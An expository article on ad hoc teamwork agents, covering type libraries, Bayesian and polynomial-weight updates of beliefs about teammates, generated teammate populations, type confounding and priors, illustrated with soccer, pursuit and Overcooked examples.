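# Type-based reasoning and partner modeling in ad hoc teamwork agents

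## What an ad hoc teamwork agent has to do

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation on a shared task with previously unknown teammates, without prior coordination. For example, a robot might join a pickup soccer game with robots that come from other laboratories and run other software, where nobody has agreed on signals, positions or who takes the ball. It has to work out from watching its teammates whether they are forwards or defenders, and whether they are better or worse than it is. If the team has no goalkeeper, it should go in goal. If its teammates are weak, it should go to the ball more often.

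*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) used the soccer example to challenge AI researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which each can contribute. An agent here is any program or robot that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. The paper's other examples were rescue robots arriving at an earthquake site from different parts of the world, and a trading program that has to work with older software nobody can change anymore.

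The challenge is to design a single agent that can join a team. This agent is called the ad hoc agent, or the ego agent in some papers. To compare two candidates, Stone and colleagues proposed drawing a team that already does the task acceptably, removing one member at random, and letting each candidate fill the gap. The better ad hoc teammate is the candidate whose teams score higher over many such draws.

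### Joint training and zero-shot coordination

Most research on cooperating machines starts from an easier position, in which one designer controls the whole team. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward, and they usually practice with the same partners they will later play with. They tend to settle on conventions that work only inside the group. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, cite several studies in which good scores within the training team came at the expense of poor scores with strangers. A designer working on ad hoc teamwork controls one agent and takes the teammates as they are. (In a recent extension, N-agent ad hoc teamwork, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat in *Shapley Machine*, the designer controls several members of a mixed team.)

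Zero-shot coordination is closer to ad hoc teamwork, and the two are easy to confuse. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever, once, without talking, and score a point if they pick the same one. Guessing scores 0.1 points on average. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Agents that learn by self-play, each with a copy of itself as partner, settle on one of the nine full-value levers. Nothing in the game distinguishes these nine, so separately trained agents usually settle on different ones, and a stranger guessing among them scores 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is unique, so two designers who both notice this will choose it. Other-play, the algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this lever by training the agent with a partner that sees the game under random relabelings.

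*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-shot coordination as a setting in which independent parties agree on the learning algorithm and communicate nothing else before the test. The test is cross-play, in which researchers pair agents that did not train together and record their joint return. Agreeing on an algorithm may not be enough for agents to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the other-play algorithm does not consistently choose between equally good but incompatible solutions when players have no common labels for actions and observations.

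An ad hoc agent cannot count on a partner built for the same purpose. Hu and colleagues also distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination by whether the agent learns during play. In work on ad hoc teamwork, the agent usually learns about its teammates as it plays, while a zero-shot agent has no time to update its policy. This distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a policy is a rule that turns what an agent has seen so far into probabilities for its next action, so even a fixed policy can react to a partner's moves. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ad hoc teamwork for agents whose parameters never change after training and which adapt only through the growing history they take as input. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork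 in which all agents receive identical rewards. What the designer may assume about the partner seems a more dependable way to tell the settings apart than whether the agent learns during play.

### Types, posteriors and best responses

A short game leaves little time to learn a stranger's behavior from scratch. Stone and colleagues suggested giving the agent a toolbox, with each tool suited to one class of teammates, and a method for recognizing which class it faces. Type-based agents implement this idea. A type is a hypothesized teammate behavior that specifies the probability of each action in each situation. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program whose input is the history of play, so a type can be a hand-written rule, a decision tree fitted to old games, or a player that itself learns. The type library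 is the set of types the ad hoc agent considers possible.

Suppose the soccer robot's library holds two types of forward. With the ball near goal, a "shooter" shoots 80% of the time and passes 20%, while a "passer" shoots 30% and passes 70%. The robot has no reason to favor either, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, its prior. Then the forward passes. Bayes' rule weights each type by the probability it gave to that action:

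P(passer | one pass) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

The agent's probabilities over types after observing the teammate are its posterior. A second pass moves the passer to 0.92. For any type θ and history of play H, the rule reads

P(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

where P(θ) is the prior, the sum runs over every type θ′ in the library, and L(H | θ), in the standard version, is the product of the probabilities that θ gave to the actions the teammate actually took.

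The robot still has to decide where to run. Suppose running into open space leads to a goal 40% of the time with a passer and 10% with a shooter, while waiting for a rebound leads to a goal 20% of the time with a passer and 40% with a shooter. The best response to a teammate is the policy that earns the highest team return with that teammate, where return is the total reward over a game, often with later rewards discounted. Here, the best response is to run into space with the passer and wait for the rebound with the shooter. While the robot is unsure which type its teammate is, it can average the value of each option over its posterior. At even odds, waiting for the rebound yields 0.30 expected goals and running into space yields 0.25. After the robot sees a single pass, waiting yields 0.24 and running yields 0.33, so it should run.

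*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, has the compact definition

BR(π₋ₑ) ∈ arg max over π of J(π, π₋ₑ)

where π₋ₑ is the joint policy of the teammates and J the expected return. In large games nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers usually approximate it by training an agent with the teammate in question.

The agent then works in a loop: it observes what its teammates did, updates the posterior, and takes the action with the highest expected return under that posterior. In a game of many moves, the expected return has to include later moves and account for what the agent will have learned by then. A move with a low immediate return can therefore be worth making because the teammate's reaction will reveal its type. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, introduces PLASTIC, an algorithm that runs a loop of this sort using knowledge from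 earlier teammates.

### From Harsanyi to the stochastic Bayesian game

The word "type" comes from game theory. In 1967 John Harsanyi used types to analyze games of incomplete information, in which players lack facts about one another that matter to their decisions. He represented each player's private information as a type, which determines the player's payoffs and how it plays, and assumed that types are drawn from a probability distribution that all players know. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that this last assumption was the controversial one at the time. An ad hoc agent cannot make that assumption, because nobody has told it which kinds of teammates exist or how common each kind is.

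Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, adapted the idea. Harsanyi's games have neither states nor time, so they combined them with stochastic games, a model from 1953 in which the players' actions move play from one state to the next. A round of the resulting stochastic Bayesian game goes as follows:

1. The type distribution draws a type for every player, and each player learns only its own.
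2. Each player picks an action, with probabilities that depend on its type and on the whole history so far.
3. Each player collects a payoff, and the game moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the joint action.

The task is complete when play reaches a designated final state. The ad hoc agent controls one player and knows everything about the game except the other players' true types and the distribution from which those types are drawn. It uses a user-supplied library of types in place of the true types, and the posterior in place of the distribution.

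The type distribution can give each player one type for the whole game or let the type change between rounds. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used changing types when visitors to a science exhibition played Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma against their agent, because they expected people to switch between several simple habits. The model gives every player its own payoff function, so it covers games like these that are not team tasks, and cooperation is a further assumption.

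### What the method takes for granted

Barrett and colleagues assume that all agents share the same goals, so the ad hoc agent need not consider how a teammate might exploit it. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues also allows teammates to have private aims that do not conflict with the team's, such as a striker's wish to earn a contract bonus for goals. Both assumptions rule out saboteurs. Teammates must also be competent enough for the task to be possible, so the 2010 procedure draws only teams above a minimum expected score. Many experiments simplify the problem further by using teammates that do not learn during play. Jing and colleagues keep the partner's policy fixed so that any adaptation they measure comes from the ad hoc agent.

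The type-based method also assumes that the library resembles the people or programs the agent will meet. Bayes' rule does little to protect the agent when this assumption is false, because it only compares types with one another and the posterior always adds up to one. Suppose a forward shoots when free and passes when a defender closes in. This player is outside the library, meaning that no type there matches its true behavior. After seeing two passes under pressure, the robot nevertheless assigns a 92% probability to "passer." It runs into space for a pass, but the forward is now free and shoots.

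Barrett and colleagues measured the resemblance by scoring how well the agent's predictions matched its teammates' true action probabilities. A perfect match scores 1, treating every action as equally likely scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The teammates played a pursuit game on a 20 × 20 grid, and the agent began with a library of four hand-coded types. When the teammates came from those four types, so the agent only had to identify which one it faced, the score was 0.36. With teammates programmed by students in two computer science classes, it fell to 0.16 and 0.10. Models learned from student programs raised it to 0.32 and 0.30, and for the second class it was still 0.28 when the learned set left out the current teammate.

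The students' programs apparently had more in common with each other than with the researchers' four rules. Nobody had planned this similarity, and the students had heard nothing about ad hoc teams. But they had all been solving the same kind of assignment, so a library built from one group's programs may match unfamiliar teammates from other sources less well.

### The test games

Five games recur in the experiments. In one of them, the pursuit game, four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey in as few steps as possible, on a grid whose opposite edges connect. All agents see each other's positions and move at the same time. The ad hoc agent plays one of the predators, and its best move can depend on whether a teammate rushes to the nearest free cell beside the prey or leaves that cell to a predator farther away.

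Half field offense is a simplified version of simulated robot soccer played on half the field. The attacking team, which includes the ad hoc agent, tries to score within 50 seconds and loses if the defense captures the ball or the ball leaves that half. Barrett and colleagues use a small version with two attackers against two defenders and a full version with four against five. The ad hoc agent's teammates are programs written for the 2013 RoboCup competition.

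Level-based foraging also takes place on a grid, where every player and every piece of food has a level. Players standing next to a piece of food can load it if their levels add up to at least the food's level, so a level-3 item may need a level-1 and a level-2 player to arrive together. One simple type always heads for the nearest food it can see, and another heads for the food closest to the center of the group.

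In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver dishes. Each dish earns 20 points in the version that *JaxAHT* uses. The kitchen's layout determines how much the cooks depend on each other. OvercookedV2, which Jing and colleagues use, restricts what each cook can see, changes the recipe after each successful delivery and deducts points for wrong dishes.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, so they rely on hints from the others. The full game has five colors and five ranks, and the highest score is 25. The rules limit what a player may say in a hint, so much depends on what partners infer from it, and strangers have had no chance to agree on how to interpret hints.

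## Building a library of teammate types

A type-based agent can recognize only the behaviors in its library, so designers have to fill the library before the first game. They can write behaviors by hand, fit models to teammates they have observed, leave some of a behavior's parameters for the agent to estimate during play, or use a learning algorithm to generate new teammates. They also have to decide how much variation a single type should cover and what prior probability to give each type.

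### Hand-coded behaviors

The pursuit library of Barrett and colleagues contains four hand-written predators. Two are deterministic. The greedy predator moves to the nearest free cell, while the teammate-aware predator leaves that cell to others. The other two act partly at random. One sometimes takes a longer route to the greedy predator's destination, and the other picks a new destination near the prey at every step, so it closes in slowly. A single unexpected move rules out either deterministic predator, but the random ones share many possible moves, so the agent stays uncertain for longer.

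A hand-written library needs no data and little computing, but it needs someone who knows the game well. Barrett and colleagues wrote none for half field offense because they had difficulty defining a representative set of soccer behaviors. They also acknowledged that their four predators might be biased, since the person who designed them was thinking about ad hoc teamwork. Teammates written for other purposes may do things that this person never considered.

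The four rules still worked well with unfamiliar teammates. On the 20 × 20 grid, teams written by 29 students caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps when they included an ad hoc agent that planned with the four rules, and 9.97 times when a copy of the student's own predator took its place. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that planning with wrong models beat the predator the student had designed for the team. However, the ad hoc agent also used a search algorithm that simulated many continuations of the game before each move, which the students' predators may have lacked. Some of the advantage presumably comes from this planning and would remain even with a worse library. An agent that planned with the teammates' true behavior did better still.

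### Models learned from past teammates

The alternative is to watch real teammates and copy what they do. Barrett, Stone and colleagues, in *Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent that learns its types in this way, and the method later became part of PLASTIC. For the pursuit game it works as follows:

1. The agent watches a team of four predators by one student for 50,000 steps. Every predator's move is one training example, so each team yields 200,000 examples.
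2. It describes each example with 16 features. Most are positions relative to the predator in question. Others record whether the predator is next to the prey, which cells around the prey are occupied, and the predator's last two moves, because a few of the students' programs seemed to keep a slowly changing internal state.
3. It fits a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the features and arrives at a prediction of the next move.
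4. It repeats this for every past team and stores one tree for each.

All of this happens before the game, and during play the agent updates only its probabilities over the trees. Barrett and colleagues tried several other kinds of classifier, but trees gave the best combination of accuracy and training time. They chose 50,000 steps to have more than enough data, and preliminary tests suggested that fewer would be enough.

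The experiments gave agents less and less information about their teammates to measure how much performance drops when they rely on learned models. Replacing the teammates' true behavior with the correct tree lowered the score a little. Making the agent find the correct tree among 29 lowered it somewhat further, and removing the current team's tree from the library lowered it again. Even then, the agent caught the prey more often than a copy of the student's own predator did. It also did well when the trees came from one class and the teammates from another, although both classes took the same instructor's workshop, a year apart.

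Learned types cover only teammates that have already been observed, and they may predict poorly in situations those teammates rarely reached. Each tree was learned from four predators written by the same student, and an ad hoc agent that moves differently could lead the team into positions that hardly occur in those 50,000 steps.

For half field offense, PLASTIC instead learns and stores one policy for each past team, because positions on the field are continuous and planning ahead with a model of the game is slow and error-prone. It also keeps records of how each team moved so that it can judge whether a new team resembles a past one. With stored policies, the agent doesn't have to plan during play, but the library can need more entries when teammates behave differently from one another. Seven known behaviors and three teammates give 84 possible teams, each of which could need its own policy,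 while an agent that plans would need only seven behavior models.

### Learning from fewer examples

Collecting hundreds of thousands of examples is impractical in many tasks. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, try to use fewer by giving the agent knowledge of the task as logical rules. They test this in Fort Attack, a game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. One rule is that an agent can only shoot others within its range. Another is a default assumption that attackers usually spread out, which the agent can withdraw when it sees a frontal attack. This is called non-monotonic reasoning because new facts can overturn earlier conclusions.

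The agent uses the rules to determine which actions are possible and small learned models to predict which ones the others will choose. These models are "fast and frugal" trees, in which the answer to any question can lead directly to a decision. A separate tree for each action predicts whether it will happen, such as whether a given guard will shoot, and another tree combines these answers into a predicted move. The researchers trained the trees on about 10,000 examples recorded from four simple policies they had written. Learning from hand-written policies reduces the data needed, but the models are again limited by the behavior the designer can imagine.

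In half field offense, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, learned from 300 games per team. Their models predicted between 66% and 86% of moves correctly, depending on the team and the version of the game. The attackers scored in the following shares of games:

| Ad hoc agent | Two attackers, two defenders | Four attackers, five defenders |
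| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and learned models | 79% | 30% |
| Rules only | 67% | 26% |
| PLASTIC | 80% | 20% |

Most of the ten-point lead over PLASTIC must come from something other than the types, because the agent with rules only, which has no models of its teammates, also beats PLASTIC in the full game. The lead is therefore weak evidence that 300 games make a better library than PLASTIC's larger data. The comparison is also loose, because Dodampegama and Sridharan took PLASTIC's scores from earlier publications. They used five RoboCup teams as teammates, while Barrett and colleagues used seven, and the defenders in the small game also differed. The gain over rules alone, 12 points in the small game and 4 in the full game, is better evidence for their small models.

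### Types with adjustable parameters

Two teammates can follow the same rule with different settings. A teammate that learns by trial and error, for example, has a learning rate, a discount rate for later rewards and a rate of random exploration. If the designer wants ten values of each, the library needs 1,000 copies of one type, and the agent has to run all of them after every move.

*Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes an agent that stores each type once, with a current estimate of its parameters. After each observed action, the agent improves the estimates for only some of the types. It then updates its posterior over all types as usual, computing each type's prediction at its current estimate. Running types with trial parameter values takes most of the computation time, so the agent saves time by updating few estimates.

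Suppose the soccer robot's library has a forward with one open parameter p, the probability of shooting when the ball is near goal. If the forward shoots, the type gave that action probability p, and if it passes, 1 − p. The robot sees a shot, another shot, a pass and a third shot. Albrecht and Stone offer three ways to estimate p:

- Gradient ascent moves the estimate a small step in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. Starting at 0.5 with steps of 0.1, it goes to 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. With a fixed step size, a hundredth shot would move it as far as the first.
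- Bayesian updating keeps a whole curve of probabilities over p. Starting from a flat curve, the four actions give one proportional to p³(1 − p), which peaks at 0.75 and becomes harder to move as evidence accumulates. The method stores the curve as a polynomial of fixed degree, so it has to fit a new approximation after every update, and the fitted curve can dip below zero between the sampled points.
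- Global optimization looks for the value that makes the entire history most probable, again 0.75. It avoids the approximation but has to run each candidate value through all past moves.

The agent also needs a rule for choosing which types' parameter estimates to update. It can sample types from the posterior, on the expectation that a probable type is the true one. But the true type may look improbable only because its parameter estimates are still wrong, in which case they seldom improve. The agent can also favor types whose estimates have recently changed a lot, while occasionally trying the others. This helps estimates settle quickly, but it may neglect a type whose parameters affect behavior only in rare situations.

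Using a single estimate causes two problems. First, if the true type assigns zero probability at the current estimate to an action the teammate takes, it can be ruled out permanently before the agent has found the right value. Albrecht and Stone therefore replace zeros with very small probabilities. Second, types with memory may require extra computation. A learning teammate's stored values depend on its learning rate, so when the agent revises its estimate of that rate, it may have to recompute those values from the start of the game.

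In level-based foraging, updating the parameter estimates for a single type after each observation was often enough for good performance, and teams completed substantially more tasks than with random estimates. But random estimates are a weak baseline. The method also assumes that the true type is in the library and that its parameters stay fixed. Open parameters let a library cover many versions of a behavior the designer has thought of, but if p is the only open parameter, the library still excludes a forward that shoots only when free of defenders.

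### Artificially generated populations

A learning algorithm can also produce the teammates. Each trained policy can serve as a type, but researchers more often train one ad hoc agent with partners drawn from the whole population of policies.

The simplest generator in *JaxAHT* is Fictitious Co-Play. It trains several teams by self-play, each from a different random seed, and saves copies of each team at several stages, from unskilled to fully trained. The ad hoc agent then learns to play with all of these copies, which stay fixed.

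The saved stages vary in skill, but different conventions have to come from the seeds. The lever game of Hu and colleagues shows why this may fail. If self-play settles on each of the nine full-value levers with equal probability, nine seeds will on average reach only about six of them, because some seeds land on the same lever. None will settle on the 0.9 lever, which a partner trained with other-play chooses. In larger games, some conventions may be much easier to learn than others, and then extra seeds mostly add copies of the easy ones. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) had a similar problem in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, where the decision trees they bred to play two-player games tended to become very similar or identical unless the selection criterion also rewarded dissimilarity.

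BRDiv directly rewards differences in the responses that teammates require. It trains a set of pairs, each made up of a teammate and a partner that learns to be its best response, and also tries every teammate with every other partner. Training raises the returns of the matched pairs and widens the gap between them and the mismatched pairs. In an Overcooked kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, for example, a clockwise cook and a counterclockwise cook might each earn 200 points with their own partners but only 120 with the other's, because mismatched cooks keep bumping into each other. The gap is 80. Two clockwise cooks who wait in different spots would earn 200 with either partner, so the gap would be zero and the objective wouldn't reward having both. This is a sensible criterion for a library, since an ad hoc agent gains little from distinguishing teammates that call for the same response.

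In BRDiv, the designer has to choose how much weight to give the gap relative to the matched returns. L-BRDiv instead maximizes the matched returns while requiring each one to exceed the mismatched returns in its row and column by a set margin. It increases the weight on a requirement while the population violates it and reduces the weight once the population satisfies it.

CoMeDi adds conventions one at a time. It finds the earlier convention that works best with the new one, then trains the new one to perform well when paired with a copy of itself and badly when paired with that earlier convention.

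ROTATE creates teammates that target the ad hoc agent's current weaknesses. It trains a teammate with which the agent has high regret, meaning that the best response to this teammate would get a much higher return than the agent does. It then adds the teammate to the population, trains the agent with the whole population, and repeats.

All four objectives reward some form of incompatibility, and a teammate can be incompatible simply by refusing to work. Suppose the counterclockwise cook begins each game by turning around twice, and its own partner has learned to do the same. If the other player does not respond, the cook stands in the corridor and blocks it. The matched return is still 200, but the mismatched return is now zero, so the gap grows from 80 to 200. BRDiv would score this as a great improvement, even though the population has gained no new way of cooking, only a cook that sabotages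 players who don't return its signal. The same cook would also produce high regret, because its own partner does well and everyone else fails.

CoMeDi counters this with "mixed play". At the start of some training games, the teammate's partner switches between a copy of the teammate and an agent that follows the incompatible convention. The copy then plays the rest of the game, and the teammate earns reward for playing well from that point. A cook that gives up after a failed greeting loses this reward, because a bad opening no longer reveals who its partner will be for the rest of the game. Mixed play discourages sabotage, but it cannot guarantee that the resulting teammates behave like any person or any other laboratory's agent.

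Generating populations of teammates requires no human data and little knowledge of how to play well, but it does require computation. JaxAHT reports that three million steps of level-based foraging on one graphics processor took 44 minutes with the original implementation of BRDiv and under two minutes with its own. At that speed, a designer can generate many populations. Making them resemble real teammates is harder, and no algorithm was consistently the best in JaxAHT's benchmark.

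### How much variation to put in one type

Every library groups individuals that differ somewhat. In the earlier pursuit experiments, Barrett and colleagues counted all predators written by one student as one type, although their chance of standing still on a given move ranged from 0 to 20% in the test. In training, it was 10% for all of them. Such grouping works as long as one response suits every member of the group, but even then training can pick the wrong response.

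Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, illustrate this with medical records of two treatments for kidney stones. Patients with kidney stones play the part of a teammate type, the size of the stone distinguishes individuals within it, and the treatments are the agent's two possible policies. These are the recoveries:

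| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery is better for both small and large kidney stones, but closed surgery looks better overall because most of the open operations were on large stones, which are harder to treat. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An agent that learns one response for the whole type from the overall results will choose closed surgery, which is worse for both sizes of stone.

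The same can happen when an agent trains with teammates. Perhaps it tries one policy mostly with able teammates and another mostly with weak ones, because of how it explores or which games are in its records. Then the policies' average returns partly reflect who the teammates were. Xing and colleagues call this type confounding. In their notation, the agent wants to know

Σ P(success | π, n) P(n | θ)

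where π is its policy, θ the type, and the sum runs over the individuals n within the type. What it gets from its pooled experience is

Σ P(success | π, n) P(n | π, θ)

in which the mix of individuals depends on the policy. More data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the second sum.

Their method, CTCAT, corrects the mix by weighting each interaction by P(π | θ) / P(π | θ, n), which is how often the agent uses the policy with the type as a whole divided by how often it uses it with this individual. Half of all patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did, so each open operation on a small stone counts about 2.05 times. Each one on a large stone counts 0.65 times. The weighted success rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery, which reverses the ranking. CTCAT learned similar estimates of 84% and 79%, while Q-learning, a standard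 trial-and-error method, estimated 77% and 83%.

Xing and colleagues also built a pursuit game with two predators and four prey, in which the agent chose among four prepared policies. One policy was best with every teammate. When they skewed the mix of teammates the agent trained with, they could lead four existing ad hoc teamwork methods, as well as CTCAT without its weights, to favor a worse policy. The full CTCAT method still chose the best one. When the agents watched for longer before choosing, most of the existing methods chose correctly about 10 percentage points more often, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT.

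The test was deliberately simple, and the correction requires the agent to know during training which individual it is playing with, information it may not have. It also requires that no other hidden factor influence both the agent's policy and the outcome. Most importantly, CTCAT assumes that everybody in the type shares a best response. If half the "passers" want the robot to run left and half want it to run right, weighting cannot produce a response that suits both, and the designer has to split the type. Each narrower type then has fewer training examples, and the agent has more types to tell apart.

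### How probable to make each type

The last part of the library is the prior over types. Most experimenters make all types equally probable, as Barrett and colleagues did in PLASTIC. The choice of prior may seem to matter little, because a few observations can change the posterior a great deal.

Albrecht and colleagues tested this on 78 two-player games, each played for 100 or 10,000 rounds, in which each player had two actions. The players ranked the same outcome first in 21 of the games and different outcomes first in the other 57. The agent's library held the other player's true type and nine random types. They repeated the experiment with three ways of generating types: decision trees, neural networks, and simple agents that lead, follow or punish.

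The study compared ten priors, with the uniform one as the baseline. A random prior gave almost no probability to half of the types, to test whether concentrating the probability was enough to have an effect. Four priors gave more probability to types that would lead to high payoffs for the agent, for the other player, or for both, measured by the sum or the product of their payoffs. These priors raised the values to the tenth power to exaggerate the differences. If the agent could earn 3 points a round with one type and 2 with another, the first would start with about 98% of the probability. The remaining four priors set the probabilities to minimize the worst expected loss from planning for one type when another was true.

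The prior had a significant effect on long-run payoffs for every kind of type, opponent and game. The agent often identified the other player after three to five rounds, and usually in under 20, but by then its opening moves had already influenced how the other player treated it. For example, one generated type plays its part in an agreed sequence until its partner deviates, and from then on plays only the strategy that maximizes its own worst-case payoff, so an agent whose prior leads it to deviate in the first round cannot undo this by recognizing the type in the fifth.

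Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because an agent that plans deeply enough can notice a poor start and correct for it. In other cases it increased the effect, because types that look alike over the next move or two may differ later, which can lead agents with different priors to open differently. The automatically computed priors also improved the quantities they targeted, such as the agent's own payoff, fairly consistently across the scenarios. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that a computer could set the prior without a designer's judgment.

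This evidence is encouraging for ad hoc teamwork but indirect, because most of the 78 games involve some conflict of interest and none has more than two players. The true type was also always in the library, so the experiment doesn't show whether a computed prior helps or hurts when a teammate's type is missing from it.

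## Inferring the teammate's type and choosing actions

Once the agent has a library of types and a prior over them, it can start playing. After each of the teammate's moves, it updates its probabilities and uses them to choose its own action. Designers can implement each step in several ways, so two agents with the same library can behave quite differently.

### Bayes' rule and polynomial weights

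The agent can apply Bayes' rule after each move by multiplying each type's current probability by the probability that type assigned to the teammate's latest action, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. A type that assigns zero probability to any observed action is therefore ruled out permanently.

Suppose the library holds two types with equal priors, and the agent watches its teammate take ten actions. Type A assigns a probability of 1 to each of the first nine and 0 to the tenth. Type B assigns 0.2 to every action, which is equivalent to guessing at random among the five moves of the pursuit game. After nine actions, the posterior probability of A is almost 1. The tenth action reduces it to 0, leaving the agent with only type B, which predicts the teammate's actions no better than chance.

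Barrett and colleagues avoid this in PLASTIC with polynomial weights, an update that lowers a type's weight by a bounded amount after each poor prediction:

loss = 1 − P(action | type)

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The agent then rescales the weights as before. The parameter η (eta) is at most 0.5, so even the worst prediction at most halves a type's weight. In the example with η = 0.5, type A keeps its full weight for nine actions and loses half of it on the tenth. Type B has a loss of 0.8 every time, so its weight is multiplied by 0.6 after each action and falls to about 0.006 after ten. After rescaling, A's weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.006) ≈ 0.988.

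| Update | Type A after nine actions | Type A after ten actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 0.9999995 | 0 |
| Polynomial weights, η = 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Polynomial weights, η = 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

With a small η, the agent is less likely to dismiss a type after a few unexpected actions, but it takes longer to identify the right one. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) uses η = 0.1 for robot soccer, a value chosen by trial.

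The tiny probabilities that Albrecht and Stone put in place of zeros would also keep type A from being ruled out here. With 0.001 instead of 0 for the tenth action, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.9999. The two remedies give different results when A makes more mistakes, because each mistake divides A's weight by 1,000 under Bayes' rule and by 2 under polynomial weights. If A is wrong three times out of ten, its probability is about 0.01 under Bayes' rule and 0.95 under polynomial weights. Which result is more useful depends on how the agent uses it. Type B never gives the teammate's action a very low probability, but an agent that relies on A's predictions will be in the right place seven times out of ten.

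Polynomial weights can favor the wrong type when teammates act randomly. Barrett and colleagues write that the weights are guaranteed to converge to the true type if the library contains it. This holds when the true type is deterministic, since it never loses any weight. But suppose a forward goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the library contains this type and one that always goes left. The true type's average loss is 0.48 per move, compared with 0.40 for "always left". With η = 0.1, after 600 moves to the left and 400 to the right, "always left" outweighs the true type by about 1,200 to one. Bayes' rule would have eliminated "always left" at the first move to the right.

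The theory behind the algorithm concerns regret, the gap between the agent's total loss and that of the best single type in hindsight. The type with the lowest loss need not be the true one, because a type that exaggerates the teammate's most common action can have a lower average loss. This error may do little harm if a forward who usually goes left calls for the same response as one who always does. It is more serious if the robot has to guard against the 40% of cases in which the forward doesn't go left.

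Barrett and colleagues chose polynomial weights because they expected the library to be imperfect. They mention only informal tests in which this gentler update did better than Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is the safer choice when a designer has good reason to trust the library.

### What the posterior converges to

Even when the library contains every true type, the right update depends on how teammates get their types. Albrecht and colleagues analyze three forms of the posterior under this assumption of a complete library in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*.

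The standard posterior, called the product posterior, multiplies the probabilities a type gives to the teammate's observed actions over the whole history. It works when each teammate keeps one type for the whole game. If the prior gives every type in the library some probability, the agent's predictions of future play eventually get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved this in 1993 for games without states. Albrecht and colleagues extend it to games with states by treating the environment as another player whose moves are the state changes.

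An agent can predict its partner's moves correctly without knowing the partner's type. For example, suppose a partner cooperates as long as the agent does, but each time the agent defects, the partner may stop cooperating for good. The probability of this is 0.1 in one version of the type and 0.5 in the other. An agent that starts at even odds and never defects sees the same behavior from both versions, so its odds stay even. If it defects once and the partner stops cooperating, the posterior for the 0.5 version rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83. It then stays there, because both versions now defect forever. The agent predicts every remaining move correctly, but it may still be 83% sure of the wrong version. The guarantee of correct predictions covers only the play that the agent's own choices bring about, so the agent may not know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

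The product posterior fails when teammates change type during the game. Suppose a teammate draws a new type before each round, with equal chances of "always A" and "always B". Once the agent has seen both actions, both types have a product of zero and the posterior is undefined. Polynomial weights would avoid the zeros but could still give the wrong odds. With η = 0.5, three more A's than B's would put the odds at 8 to 1 for "always A", although both types are equally likely in the next round.

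For such teammates, Albrecht and colleagues propose the sum posterior, which adds up the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

L(H | θ) = Σ P(action at time t | θ)

where the sum runs over all past moves. After six A's and four B's, the sums are 6 and 4, so the posterior is 0.6 and 0.4. In the long run it approaches the true mix of one half each.

When types overlap, the sum posterior can stay uncertain however many moves the robot observes. In the introductory soccer example, the passer passes 70% of the time near goal and the shooter 20%. If the forward is always a passer, each move adds 0.58 on average to the passer's sum and 0.38 to the shooter's, so the posterior for "passer" settles at 0.58 / 0.96 ≈ 0.60. The product posterior would reach near certainty within a few dozen moves.

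Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution of types if two quantities go to zero as the game goes on:

- Average overlap measures how far the types agree. For each observed action that at least two types considered possible, it takes the mean of the probabilities all types gave to that action, and then averages over time. It is 0 if no two types ever allow the same observed action.
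- Average stochasticity measures how random the types are. It is 0 if every type always has one certain action and 1 if every type chooses uniformly at random.

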